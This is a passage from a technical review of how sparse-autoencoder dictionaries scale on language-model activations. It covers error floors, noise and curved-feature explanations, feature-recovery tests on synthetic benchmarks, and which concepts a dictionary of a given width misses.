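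*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) compared curve shapes more systematically, using 844 of Google's dictionaries that cover all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Only six layers had the three or more widths needed to estimate a floor. At five of those six, a curve with a floor fitted better than three alternatives, including a sum of two powers like the one above, after adjusting for the number of adjustable constants in each curve. This is some evidence for a floor, or at least for a part of the error that hardly changes between 16,000 and a million latents.

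Including a floor in the formula also changes how much extra width appears to help. At three layers of Gemma 2 2B, the exponent on the width was between 0.38 and 0.40 with a floor and between 0.12 and 0.23 without one. Most layers of these models have dictionaries of only two widths, which is too few to distinguish a slowly falling curve from a quickly falling one that is close to its floor.

### What could make the curve flatten

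A dictionary with a latent for every feature should have an error close to zero, provided it can use enough latents on each token and its encoder is good. The fitted floors for GPT-4 and Gemma are mostly near 0.2, so finding every feature cannot explain them by itself. Something else must account for the remaining fifth of the variance, and it may have flattened the curve long before the dictionary had found every feature.

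A rare feature contributes little to the average error. A model might have 10 million features of equal strength in nearly perpendicular directions, with 100,000 of them each present on one token in a thousand and the other 9.9 million each present on one token in a billion. The average token would then have 100 common features and 0.01 rare ones, so the rare features would account for about 0.01% of the variance. The error would drop almost to zero at 100,000 latents and level off there, even though the dictionary had found only 1% of the features.

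In a real model, there is probably no such gap between common and rare features. If frequencies tail off gradually, each doubling of the dictionary's width adds a few more features that each explain slightly less variance, so the error falls more and more slowly. To test whether rare features cause the levelling-off, researchers can train the dictionary on text about an unusual subject. If they do, new latents should appear and the error on that text should fall, even if the average error on ordinary text barely changes. Only increasing the width is a weaker test, because the new latents may represent finer versions of common features.

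Some of a model's activity may not be a sum of a few directions. Engels and colleagues describe an activation as a sparse sum of features plus a dense part, which could be random noise or information that a few latents cannot express. The residual error then has three parts: the dense part, the features that have no latent yet, and errors in how the dictionary represents features it has learned. If only the error from missing features shrinks as the dictionary grows, the total error levels off above zero because the other two parts remain.

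To test how the error behaves on pure noise, Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries with k = 32 on random Gaussian vectors of 768 dimensions, the same number as in GPT-2 small. As the dictionary widened, the error fell with an exponent of about −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for real activations from GPT-2 small. At these rates, making the dictionary 64 times wider cuts the error by about two-thirds on real activations but by only 15% on noise. Halving the error on noise would take more than 30 million times the width. A noisy component would therefore look almost constant over any range of widths that people can practically train. The no-floor curve for Gemma above uses this exponent of −0.04 for its slow part.

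The control experiment shows that noise would flatten the curve, but not that GPT-4's activations contain much noise, which Gao and colleagues offer only as a hypothesis. They suspect a spectrum of components, from highly structured to unstructured, with the less structured ones taking longer to learn. If the residual error is mostly noise, a second dictionary trained on it should improve with width about as slowly as the one trained on Gaussian vectors. If the error consists of ordinary features that have no latent yet, the second dictionary should do much better.

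Zaher and colleagues propose that the error could level off even without noise, because activations for related inputs may lie on a curved surface. For example, a model might represent the days of the week around a circle. A sum of a few latents describes a flat patch, so it fits a small piece of the surface well and the rest poorly. They tested this by training dictionaries with k = 32 on 150 artificial surfaces, varying the curvature and the number of dimensions independently. Among surfaces with at least seven dimensions, the number of dimensions alone explained 82% of the variation in how quickly the error fell with width. Curvature alone explained 51% of the variation in the error at the largest width, 4,096.

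The dictionaries reconstructed 13 perfectly flat surfaces almost without error, but this is a weak control because those surfaces had at most 16 dimensions, and 32 active latents were more than enough to describe any point on them. The evidence from real models is also limited. Among the six Gemma layers with usable floors, those with greater curvature had higher floors within each model, but they also had more dimensions. Still, the artificial surfaces show that the error can remain large at the widest dictionary tested even when the data are fully structured. An auditor therefore cannot assume that the error remaining at the floor is noise.

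Some error can remain because too few latents are active on each token. If 60 features are present on a token and only 32 latents can be active (k = 32), even a dictionary with a perfect latent for every feature has to leave out at least 28. Raising k without changing the dictionary's width tests for this. In a dictionary of a million latents trained on GPT-4 activations, raising k from 32 to 256 lowers the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) from 0.36 to 0.25.

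The floor falls less, by only a sixth for this eightfold increase in k. Under the formula, k would have to rise about 3,500-fold to halve it. If a low k were the main cause and most tokens had, say, 100 features, the floor should drop steeply once k passed 100. The formula has no such drop, although a smooth formula might not show one, particularly if the number of features varies widely between tokens. A slow, steady decline is closer to what dense activity would produce, since each extra latent can capture a little more of it.

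**Imperfect training.** A wider dictionary could always copy a narrower one and leave its extra latents unused, so the lowest achievable error never rises with width, but the measured error sometimes does. Zaher and colleagues found that, at an L0 of 50, dictionaries with 128,000 latents had higher errors than those with 16,000 at the first two layers of Gemma 2 9B. Google had not increased the training in proportion to the width, which left the widest dictionaries furthest from convergence. Engels and colleagues used dictionaries from the same release, so their floor of 0.186 may be too high for the same reason.

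Better training has already removed one apparent limit on how far the loss falls as width grows. Anthropic reported in April 2024 that its 2023 method often had a higher loss at large widths, along with many dead or nearly identical latents. With a new method, the loss fell consistently as the width grew into the millions. Someone who had plotted the curve with the old method might have mistaken the width where the loss stopped falling for the number of features in the model, when the cause was a fault in the training.

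The simplest check is to train the widest dictionaries for longer and see whether the error falls. Researchers can also replace the encoder with a slower search for the best combination of existing latents. Engels and colleagues did this for the Gemma dictionaries and lowered the fraction of variance unexplained by only 3 to 5%, so a poor encoder probably accounts for little of the error floor. But their search kept the original latents, so it did not test whether better training would have found better ones.

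These causes can all operate at once, and some respond to the same change. For example, raising k lowers the error on noise and on curved surfaces as well as on tokens with many features. A single error curve therefore cannot identify the cause. Researchers need at least the curves for several values of k and several lengths of training, plus the error on text where the features of interest are common.

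### Perfect reconstruction with one active latent

An error that fell to zero would not give the number of features either. Gao and colleagues point out that a dictionary of unlimited size can have a latent for every possible direction, so it can reconstruct each activation perfectly with only one active latent (k = 1).

If activations had only two dimensions, eight latents spaced evenly around a circle would put every activation within 22.5 degrees of one of them, so the error would be at most 15% of the squared length. With 100 latents, it would be at most 0.1%. The dictionary would achieve this on any data, including pure noise, and its latents would have nothing to do with the model's features. The number of latents required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so no one will build such a dictionary for a real model. But this possibility is why Gao and colleagues at first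 expected their curves to have no floor.

The fitted floors therefore cannot be literal limits. They describe dictionaries at widths people can train, and the error could drop below them at some astronomically large width. This also restricts what curvature can explain. In an appendix, Zaher and colleagues argue that when k is small, curvature leaves some error even with unlimited latents, but an unlimited dictionary could have a latent for every point on the curved surface. The paper's conclusion is more cautious and leaves open whether the floor would persist.

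Dictionaries that penalize activity instead of fixing k have a similar problem. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) concludes that latents in the mathematically best dictionary keep splitting as it grows. The best dictionary stops changing at a width that depends on the sparsity penalty and on how many different directions the data points lie in, measured from the dictionary's offset b. Points in the same direction can share a latent, and points very close to b need none. If two features vary independently in strength, almost every token with both of them lies in its own direction. Splitting may therefore end at a width closer to the number of tokens in the dataset than to the number of features.

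Even at ordinary widths, a dictionary can have a low error and bad latents. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 dictionaries on artificial data in which some features occur only together with others. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no dictionary recovered all the true features. The typical similarity between a latent and the nearest true feature was 0.5 to 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match and the experiment required 0.95 for recovery. The dictionaries used about ten times as many latents per input (L0) as there were features present, which probably explains the low error. An auditor should therefore check L0 before relying on a low error.

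### When a bend would be informative

A power law has no natural bend. At k = 32, each doubling of the width removes about 11% of GPT-4's error above the floor, whether the dictionary has a thousand latents or a billion. On linear axes, the curve looks steep on the left and flat on the right, but the place where it seems to turn depends on how far the axes extend.

If the error instead fell steadily as width increased and then levelled off in a sharp bend close to zero, the width at that bend might well reflect something about the model. To rule out the other causes, researchers would want to see the bend at the same width for a range of k, after longer training and on different text. Latents added beyond that width should die or duplicate existing ones, since there would be little error left for them to reduce.

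*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives this hope some theoretical support. It assumes that the activations can be described by a sparse dictionary with more latents than dimensions, but with fewer latents active at once than there are dimensions. It also requires the features to vary in enough different ways when they occur together. Under these and some further conditions, it proves that an efficient dictionary is unique, so any other equally efficient dictionary must contain the same directions. The number of latents would then be a property of the activations. Researchers can test the theory on real models, because it predicts that latents from small dictionaries persist in larger ones and that dictionaries trained on different data overlap.

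The weak point is the assumption that a sparse sum of dictionary features can describe the activations completely. By both Gao and colleagues' formula and the Gemma fit, dictionaries with a million latents leave more than 20% of the variance unexplained, so they give no direct evidence for this assumption. Even when the number of features has a limit, the training settings can affect whether the estimate levels off. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that, on small artificial tasks, the estimated number of features levelled off as the dictionary got wider if the sparsity penalty was suitable, but kept growing if the penalty was weak.

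Even a sharp and stable bend would show only how many features noticeably affect the error. In the example with 10 million features, the bend comes at 100,000 latents, and changing k or training for longer on ordinary text might not move it. Omitting the French feature described in the first section would change the FVU by only 0.00004, far less than the 0.001 difference between the Gemma curves with and without a floor.

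## Tests on data whose true features are known

As Shi and colleagues note, the features of a trained network are usually unknown, so researchers can directly check a feature count only on artificial data. They choose a set of directions and create each sample by adding up a few of them picked at random. They then train a dictionary on the samples and compare its latents with the original directions.

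### How to score recovery

The comparison uses cosine similarity. For two vectors of length 1, this is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Researchers often count a feature as recovered if some latent reaches a threshold, such as 0.8 (an angle of 37 degrees) or 0.95 (18 degrees). Another common score, the mean max cosine similarity, is the average over all features of each feature's highest similarity to any latent. One latent can count for several features, so some researchers pair each latent with at most one feature, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity.

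These scores can differ widely. In the imaginary model from the first section, latents 1 and 2 match Right and Forward exactly, and no latent points left, up or down. The dictionary therefore recovers two of five features, and its mean max cosine similarity is also 0.4. *SynthSAEBench* uses one-to-one pairs but ignores the sign of the similarity and averages only over the pairs. That rule pairs Left with latent 4 at 0.8, and the four pairs average 0.7, so the dictionary looks decent even though it has no latent for French. For an audit, the share of features above a threshold is more useful.

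The cosine threshold for counting a feature as recovered matters because too low an L0 makes training favour latents that blend features, and some blends are close to a true feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove this for two features, A and B, at right angles and with equal strength, when only one latent may be active. Suppose the latent for A tilts towards B by an angle θ. When A occurs alone, the tilt adds a squared error of sin²θ. When A and B occur together, it lowers the squared error from 1 to 1 − sin 2θ. If the features ever occur together, a small enough tilt lowers the average error, so the best latent is tilted. If A occurs with B as often as without it, the best tilt is about 32 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.85 with A. The latent would then count as a recovery at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.95.

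A dictionary can be useful even if its latents have a low cosine with the true features. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) considers a model that represents people's first names. One dictionary might have a latent for each name, and another might have latents for gender plus a smaller correction for each name. People could interpret either dictionary. But if the gender part is twice as long as the correction and at right angles to it, the correction has a cosine of only 0.45 with the name's full direction.

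### Comparing dictionaries of different widths

In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the company Conjecture, used artificial data to develop ways of counting features. They generated samples from 512 features, each a random direction in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. With a suitable sparsity penalty, a ReLU dictionary recovered almost all of the features at any width from 512 to about eight times that. Another group soon replicated the result, as *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023) reports.

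The researchers then looked for signs of the right width that could be detected without knowing the true features. One was the appearance of dead latents, which almost never occurred unless the dictionary had more latents than there were features. Another was a range of penalties over which both parts of the loss stayed roughly constant.

The third method compares dictionaries of different widths. It assumes that two dictionaries must agree if both have found the true features, and will usually differ if both are wrong. The procedure is to train dictionaries at many widths and penalties, find the most similar latent in each wider dictionary for every latent in a narrower one, and average the similarities. If the narrower dictionary is too small, it should contain blends of features that the wider one lacks, so agreement is low. If it has the right width, both should contain the true features,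 so agreement is high. If it is too wide, its surplus latents should have no close counterparts, so agreement falls again. The width with the highest agreement is the estimate of the number of features.

Conjecture reported that agreement peaked near the right settings on the artificial data. The assumption about dictionaries that are too small is weak, because such a dictionary might correctly learn only the most common features, and all its latents would then have close counterparts in a wider dictionary. Agreement on the artificial data actually seems to have been highest at about half the true number of features.

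The three methods gave inconsistent answers for a real language model, a six-layer transformer with 31 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. No latents died even in the widest dictionary, which suggested more than 100,000 features. The loss was flattest at around 32,000 latents. Agreement between widths was low throughout, and its weak peak might have continued beyond the widest dictionary. The researchers could not tell whether their dictionaries were too narrow or insufficiently trained, whether the activations were noisy, or whether the model's features lacked fixed directions.

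Sharkey later regretted publishing the figure of 100,000, which many people took too seriously despite the caveats, and strongly suspected that the dictionaries had been trained too little. *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report* (2023) studied a much smaller model, with 64 neurons in the layer examined. Its plots looked much more like those for artificial data, and the team "very, very tentatively" estimated 512 to 1,024 features. The team still had no independent way to check this number. Low agreement between dictionaries is also hard to interpret, since dictionaries of the same width can differ just because training started from different random weights.

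### An effective count on parity tasks

The plateau mentioned in the previous section, from *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, is the best evidence that the feature count can stop growing as dictionaries get wider. The researchers trained networks with 64 neurons on three small tasks, each of which was to determine whether the number of ones among four bits is odd or even. They then trained dictionaries with about 32 to 1,024 latents on the networks' activations. The plateau appeared at sparsity penalties of 0.1 or more, but at 0.01 the estimated number of features was still growing at the largest width. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether.

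This estimate is not a count of live latents. If pᵢ is latent i's share of the total activation over the dataset, the effective count F is:

F = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − … − pₙ ln pₙ)

F is the exponential of the entropy of the latents' shares of the activation, so it equals the number of equally used latents that would have the same entropy. Four latents with equal shares give F = 4. If one of them has 97% of the activation and the others have 1% each, F is about 1.2.

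The formula gives rare features very little weight. In one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, 21,000 latents were active at least sometimes, but the effective count was 5,600. Adding a latent with a hundred-thousandth of the total activation would raise that count by about 0.2, so an auditor looking for a rare concept would learn almost nothing from it. The formula also ignores the latents' directions, so a dictionary full of latents that each mix several features can have the same effective count as a correct one.

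To test the measure, the researchers built 100 toy networks that each compress 20 features into five neurons. The effective count from the dictionaries correlated at 0.94 with the same measure computed from the networks' weights, so the count can rank networks by how much they compress. But the researchers warn that the absolute number changes with the dictionary's settings, so only comparisons under identical settings are valid.

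The plateau on the parity tasks shows that the feature count was stable, but not that it was correct, because the researchers knew the tasks but not the features that the networks had formed to solve them. They also had no separate test of which penalties were appropriate. They treated a plateau as a sign of a good penalty and continued growth as a sign of a weak one, which someone studying a language model could not safely assume.

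### Low error from the wrong latents

In other experiments, the training objective favours a dictionary that gives the wrong count. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* describes data from two clusters in 100 dimensions, each scattered evenly in all directions around its centre. Apart from this random scatter, points differ only in which cluster they belong to, so the ideal dictionary has two latents. Yet a dictionary with 1,000 latents scores better on the training objective, because the extra latents can reproduce some of the scatter. Choosing the width by that score would greatly overestimate the number of features.

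Setting the width correctly doesn't solve the problem. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated data from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active per sample. They gave their dictionaries 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the data. They tried TopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the number of active latents over a whole batch, so some samples can use more than others.

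When all the features were equally common, the BatchTopK dictionary explained about 67% of the variance, similar to what Anthropic reported for Claude 3 Sonnet. But only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries also recovered almost none of the features, while TopK recovered 99.9%. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on how many latents can be active in each sample makes it harder for training to find an alternative to the true directions.

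They then made the features unequally common, with frequencies ranging from about one sample in 16 to one in 316,000. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. This is a problem for audits, where many of the important concepts are likely to be rare.

The data were unusually crowded, which may explain some of the failures. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.1. If 20 features are active at a strength of about 1, crosstalk gives each inactive feature a score of roughly ±0.45. Around 40 of the 3,180 inactive features will then score at least 1 by chance, so the scores alone would not identify the 20 active features, even if the true directions were known. Still, TopK's success in the easier case shows that the data contained enough information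 to find the directions.

Plascencia used less crowded data in the experiment described in the previous section. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, with about eight active at a time when no feature depended on another. The test was strict, since a dictionary with 255 correct latents would fail, but none of the 200 dictionaries came close. Together they matched 215 of a possible 51,200 features, or 0.4%.

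Neither doubling the training nor switching to the usual method of training on small random batches made a real difference. Plascencia trained another 3,300 dictionaries on small random batches, and none fully recovered the features, although a third of them had only 128 latents and could not have succeeded. Extra width helped somewhat; in one comparison, going from 256 to 512 latents raised the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6%.

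The typical best cosine of 0.5 to 0.7 overstates how well the dictionaries recovered the true features, because 256 random latents in 64 dimensions would already reach about 0.34. Their near-perfect reconstruction is also weak evidence of recovery, because they used about 75 to 120 latents per sample, more than the number of dimensions. All of them were ReLU dictionaries with weak penalties. For one feature of strength 1 with a perfect latent, even the strongest penalty lowers the ideal activation by only 1%. The experiment therefore does not show that a dictionary with a suitable L0 would fail on the same data.

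### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues also tested dictionaries on real activations, where the true features are unknown. They compared fully trained dictionaries with ones trained while some of the weights were fixed at random values. If a fully trained dictionary scores no better on some measure, a good score on that measure is poor evidence that training has found the model's features.

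They froze either the decoder, which left the latents' directions random, or the encoder, which left what activates each latent largely random. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder could change, but each latent had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The table gives results for BatchTopK dictionaries with an L0 of 160 on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Probing measures how accurately the best single latent detects a concept, where guessing would score 0.5. Editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country a city is in, without altering others.

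| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen dictionary also scored 0.88 for automated interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained one. The soft-frozen dictionary's readable latents included one for words about kindness and one for future events and deadlines. So an auditor shouldn't treat readable descriptions as proof that the latents match the model's features.

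Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they describe the random versions as matching fully trained dictionaries. Over two models and three layers, full training gave significantly better variance explained in all 30 comparisons, and significantly better probing or editing in 41 of 60. The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds, because its latents have plenty of room to learn. A latent that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to it. When the researchers raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which lowers that maximum to 0.31, variance explained fell to 0.69 and editing to 0.68, while probing fell only slightly, to 0.64.

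TopK dictionaries showed the same pattern on Gemma 2 2B, where the random versions scored close to the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that TopK's success on artificial data does not extend to real models. But they also argue that these measures cannot show whether a dictionary has found the true features. If they are right, the measures also cannot show that TopK failed to find them.

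### A benchmark with 16,384 features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's *SynthSAEBench* is a larger and more realistic test. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at a time. Some features occur much more often than others, and many tend to occur together. About two-thirds of them belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can occur only when a more general one such as "dog" is present.

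The recommended dictionaries have 4,096 latents, because dictionaries for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. Even a perfect dictionary of this size would lack latents for 12,288 features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* includes such a dictionary, built from 4,096 of the true directions, and broken ones with random or shuffled weights. A good measure should rank the perfect dictionary first and the broken ones last. It is impossible to check this on a language model.

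*SynthSAEBench* tested five types of dictionary, and none came close to perfect recovery. The researchers measured how well each latent detected its best-matching feature using F1, a score that is high only if the latent fires on most cases of the feature and on little else. Matryoshka dictionaries did best, at about 0.88. Probes trained with labels on the 4,096 most common features reached 0.974, so the activations contained the information needed to detect those features. A higher L0 made latents miss fewer cases but fire wrongly more often, so an auditor who chooses a higher L0 needs to check the extra detections by other means.

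Matching pursuit dictionaries reconstructed the data best, but their latents matched the true features poorly. These dictionaries choose latents one at a time, subtracting what each one explains before choosing the next. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, the dictionaries explained more of the variance, but their latents matched the true features even less well. This is probably because more overlap between features gives a flexible encoder more ways to combine wrong latents into a good reconstruction.

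Korznikov and colleagues also tested their four dictionary types on this benchmark and got a different ranking. TopK had the highest mean max cosine similarity, 0.64 at k = 20 and 0.83 at k = 100, while Matryoshka had the lowest, 0.31 and 0.38. The two studies used different scores and training settings, and *SynthSAEBench* did not test plain TopK, so it is unclear which type is best. In Korznikov and colleagues' results, the type with the lowest error also recovered features best. Error is therefore not always misleading, but nobody can tell from the error alone whether it is in a particular case.

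### How far the results apply to real models

Language models may not produce activations like these. *SynthSAEBench* assumes that every feature is a single direction, and its designers had to guess the number of features and how often they occur together, since nobody knows the real values. They also warn that real networks may have properties that nobody has thought to include. They tried to make the overlap between features realistic. They estimate that it is similar to what a billion features would cause in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, which has more dimensions than the synthetic activations and so can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions.

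Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that the artificial data are a best case, because they are built to be sparse sums of directions, as dictionaries assume activations are. Korznikov and colleagues similarly argue that adding realistic correlations to their data would only make recovery harder. These are good reasons to distrust a method that fails on such simple data, but they do not show that real activations are harder in every respect. A trained network can arrange its features to limit crosstalk, as the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues did, whereas the generators of the artificial data start from random directions. *SynthSAEBench* adjusts its directions slightly to reduce their overlap, but does not take into account which features occur together.

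Some evidence suggests that realistic structure makes recovery harder. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), a dictionary with four latents perfectly recovered four features that occurred independently. When one feature could occur only together with another, the dictionary merged the two directions into one latent. If the two features are equally strong and at right angles, such a latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with each, although the reconstruction can still be perfect.

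*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compares artificial and real data using a test that does not require knowing the features. When two features occur together, the active latents should be roughly those that are active for either feature alone. Wide enough dictionaries passed this test on artificial data with 70 features. On real text, some latents that were active on a noun, such as "shovel", became inactive when the noun had an adjective, as in "yellow shovel". The dictionary may be at fault, or the language model may represent a yellow shovel as something other than a shovel plus yellow. It is hard to tell which without knowing the model's features.

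## Which concepts a dictionary of a given width misses

Nobody can list the features of a real language model, so an auditor can instead list concepts, count how often each appears in text, and check which have a latent. Whether a concept has one depends mostly on how common it is compared with everything else that could use a latent, and on whether the dictionary's training text contained it.

### Why common concepts get latents first

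Training minimizes the average squared error over many tokens. Leaving out a feature that is present on a fraction p of tokens, at strength s, adds about p × s² to that error. At equal strength, a latent for a feature present on one token in a thousand lowers the error a thousand times as much as a latent for a feature present on one in a million. A dictionary too narrow to cover every feature therefore gets the lowest error by covering the common ones. Strength can make up for rarity, because covering a feature ten times as strong lowers the error as much as covering one a hundred times as common.

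Rare features are also harder to learn because training includes few examples of them. In a run of a billion tokens, a concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens appears about ten times. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a case in bird photographs where purple underparts were so rare that no latent formed for them.

*SynthSAEBench* makes the frequencies of its artificial features fall as a power of rank, because concepts in natural data follow this pattern. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* assumes that a dictionary with *n* latents trained on this artificial data learns roughly the *n* most common features.

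### Frequency and width in Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues tested how well the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet covered families of concepts. For each concept, they gave the model a prompt naming it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the last token. Sonnet described what activated each latent, and a person judged whether any description referred specifically to the concept or part of it.

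Sonnet could list all 32 London boroughs when asked and name tens of streets in many of them. Yet in their widest dictionary, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, and none for the other 13 or so.

A test of what decides whether a concept gets a latent used 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. The concepts' names were all single words with few other meanings, and their occurrences were counted in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. Elements that appeared often in that text almost always had a latent, while those that appeared rarely did not.

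In each dictionary, more frequent concepts were more likely to have a latent, and the probability followed an S-shaped curve. It passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, or about one token in a million for the narrowest dictionary, one in 2.7 million for the middle one and one in 12 million for the widest. When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the three curves nearly coincided. They concluded that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents, over 80 times as many as in their widest.

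This is the most useful guide an auditor has to what a given width can find, but it is based on concrete things whose names can be counted. Deception has no single word whose frequency an auditor could look up. Even for elements the counts were imperfect, since a search for "lead" also finds the verb. A concept at the threshold has only a 50% chance of having a latent, so one somewhat above it can still lack one.

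A reconstruction can also contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. Such combinations could cover far more concepts than there are latents. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give an upper limit in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. If each concept has its own set of one or two latents, 1,000 latents can represent at most 500,500 concepts. They caution that the count doesn't guarantee that each set picks out different inputs.

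### A worked example

Templeton and colleagues speculate that their result may be connected to Zipf's law, under which the i-th most common item is about 1/i as common as the first. Suppose the most common concept is present on one token in two, the second on one in four, the third on one in six, and so on. If the concepts are equally strong and each needs one latent, a dictionary with N live latents covers the N most common concepts.

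| Rank | Present on one token in | 16,000 latents | 1 million latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | covered | covered |
| 16,000 | 32,000 | covered (last one) | covered |
| 100,000 | 200,000 | missed | covered |
| 1 million | 2 million | missed | covered (last one) |
| 10 million | 20 million | missed | missed |

If the model has 100 million such features, the wider dictionary covers 1% of them. But these are the most common ones, so if crosstalk is negligible, they account for about 76% of the activations' average squared length. The narrower dictionary covers 0.016% of the features and 54% of the squared length.

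### Features that may be too rare to find

In a note published by Anthropic in July 2024, co-founder Chris Olah tried to estimate the total number of features from what Claude can recall. The widest dictionary, which he said had 13 million features, had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. Claude could also recall small coffee shops there and answer questions about street intersections. Olah reckoned that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features in total, or more than a billion. He added that Claude could identify him, although the dictionaries were clearly far from having a latent for "Chris Olah". There may also be many features for memorized text, each active extremely rarely.

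Olah thought it might be effectively impossible to find features rarer than some level, and the compute needed for training explains why. If each concept must appear a fixed number of times in the training text for a dictionary to learn it, as Templeton and colleagues suppose, the amount of text has to grow in proportion to the number of features. Finding a hundred times as many features would then require a dictionary a hundred times as wide, trained on a hundred times as much text, which takes about 10,000 times the compute. Olah left open whether someone might invent a method orders of magnitude more efficient.

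The argument is weak where it infers features from knowledge. Claude's ability to describe a coffee shop doesn't prove that it has a separate direction for that shop, since it might combine features for the street, the type of business and the name. The same doubt applies to the London boroughs. Olah also considered the rarest features less important because they are uncommon, but an auditor may disagree, since a phrase that triggers a hidden behavior could be very rare and still matter a great deal.

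### How latents divide among features

The rule that N latents cover the N most common features assumes that each feature needs only one latent. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out what happens with and without that assumption. They treat training as the problem of dividing a dictionary's N latents among features to minimize the total loss.

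Feature i is present on a fraction pᵢ of tokens and gets nᵢ latents. Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the average loss on that feature when it is present, including the penalty for active latents. If each latent responds to only one feature, and different features occupy perpendicular parts of the activation space, the losses simply add up:

total loss = p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + … = N

Both conditions are simplifications. Real features overlap, and absorption makes one latent respond to several of them, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge.

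If each feature is a single direction with a fixed strength of 1, a feature without a latent adds 1 to the loss whenever it is present. One latent reconstructs the feature perfectly, leaving only the sparsity penalty λ, and more latents for the same feature don't lower the loss further. The first latent for feature i lowers the total loss by pᵢ(1 − λ), where pᵢ is the probability that the feature is present. This reduction is largest for the most common features, so the best allocation of N latents gives one to each of the N most common features.

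To see how the loss falls with width, Michaud and colleagues assume that frequency declines with rank as a power law:

pᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and a larger α means that frequencies fall off faster. The loss that more latents could still remove comes from the features beyond rank N. Their frequencies add up to a total proportional to N^−α, so a long list of ordinary features can produce a power law like those fitted to real dictionaries. With α = 0.5, halving this part of the loss takes four times the width. The Zipf list above is the borderline case of α = 0, in which each doubling of the width lowers the loss by the same amount until the list runs out.

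The results for Sonnet suggest that α is close to 0 for the concepts tested. We model the threshold, which is the frequency of the rarest feature with a latent, as proportional to N^−(1+α). With α = 0.5, the roughly elevenfold increase in live latents from the narrowest dictionary to the widest would have lowered the threshold about 38-fold. The observed threshold fell by roughly the same factor as the number of live latents rose.

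### When curved features use up latents

More latents can keep improving the reconstruction of a feature that needs several dimensions, such as the circle for the days of the week. Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU dictionaries on points from a circle. The loss fell slightly as the number of latents rose from 4 to 8 to 24, with each latent covering a shorter arc. The circle could take up dozens of latents before the loss stopped falling.

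Suppose that every feature behaves in this way, with a loss that falls as a power of the number of latents it gets:

L(n) ∝ n^−β

A small β means that the loss falls slowly, so there is always a little more to gain from another latent. At the best allocation, one more latent must be equally useful on every feature that has any, or moving a latent would lower the total. The gain from another latent on feature i is proportional to pᵢ × nᵢ^−(1+β). Setting this equal for all features gives:

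nᵢ ∝ i^−γ, where γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

A feature goes without a latent once its share falls below about 1. What happens as the dictionary grows depends on which exponent is larger:

- If α is smaller than β, then γ is below 1. The number of features found grows in proportion to N, and the loss falls as N^−α, as it does for single directions.
- If β is smaller than α, then γ is above 1, and the most common features keep a fixed share of all latents however wide the dictionary becomes. The number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), and the loss falls as N^−β.

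With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times as wide finds only five times as many features.

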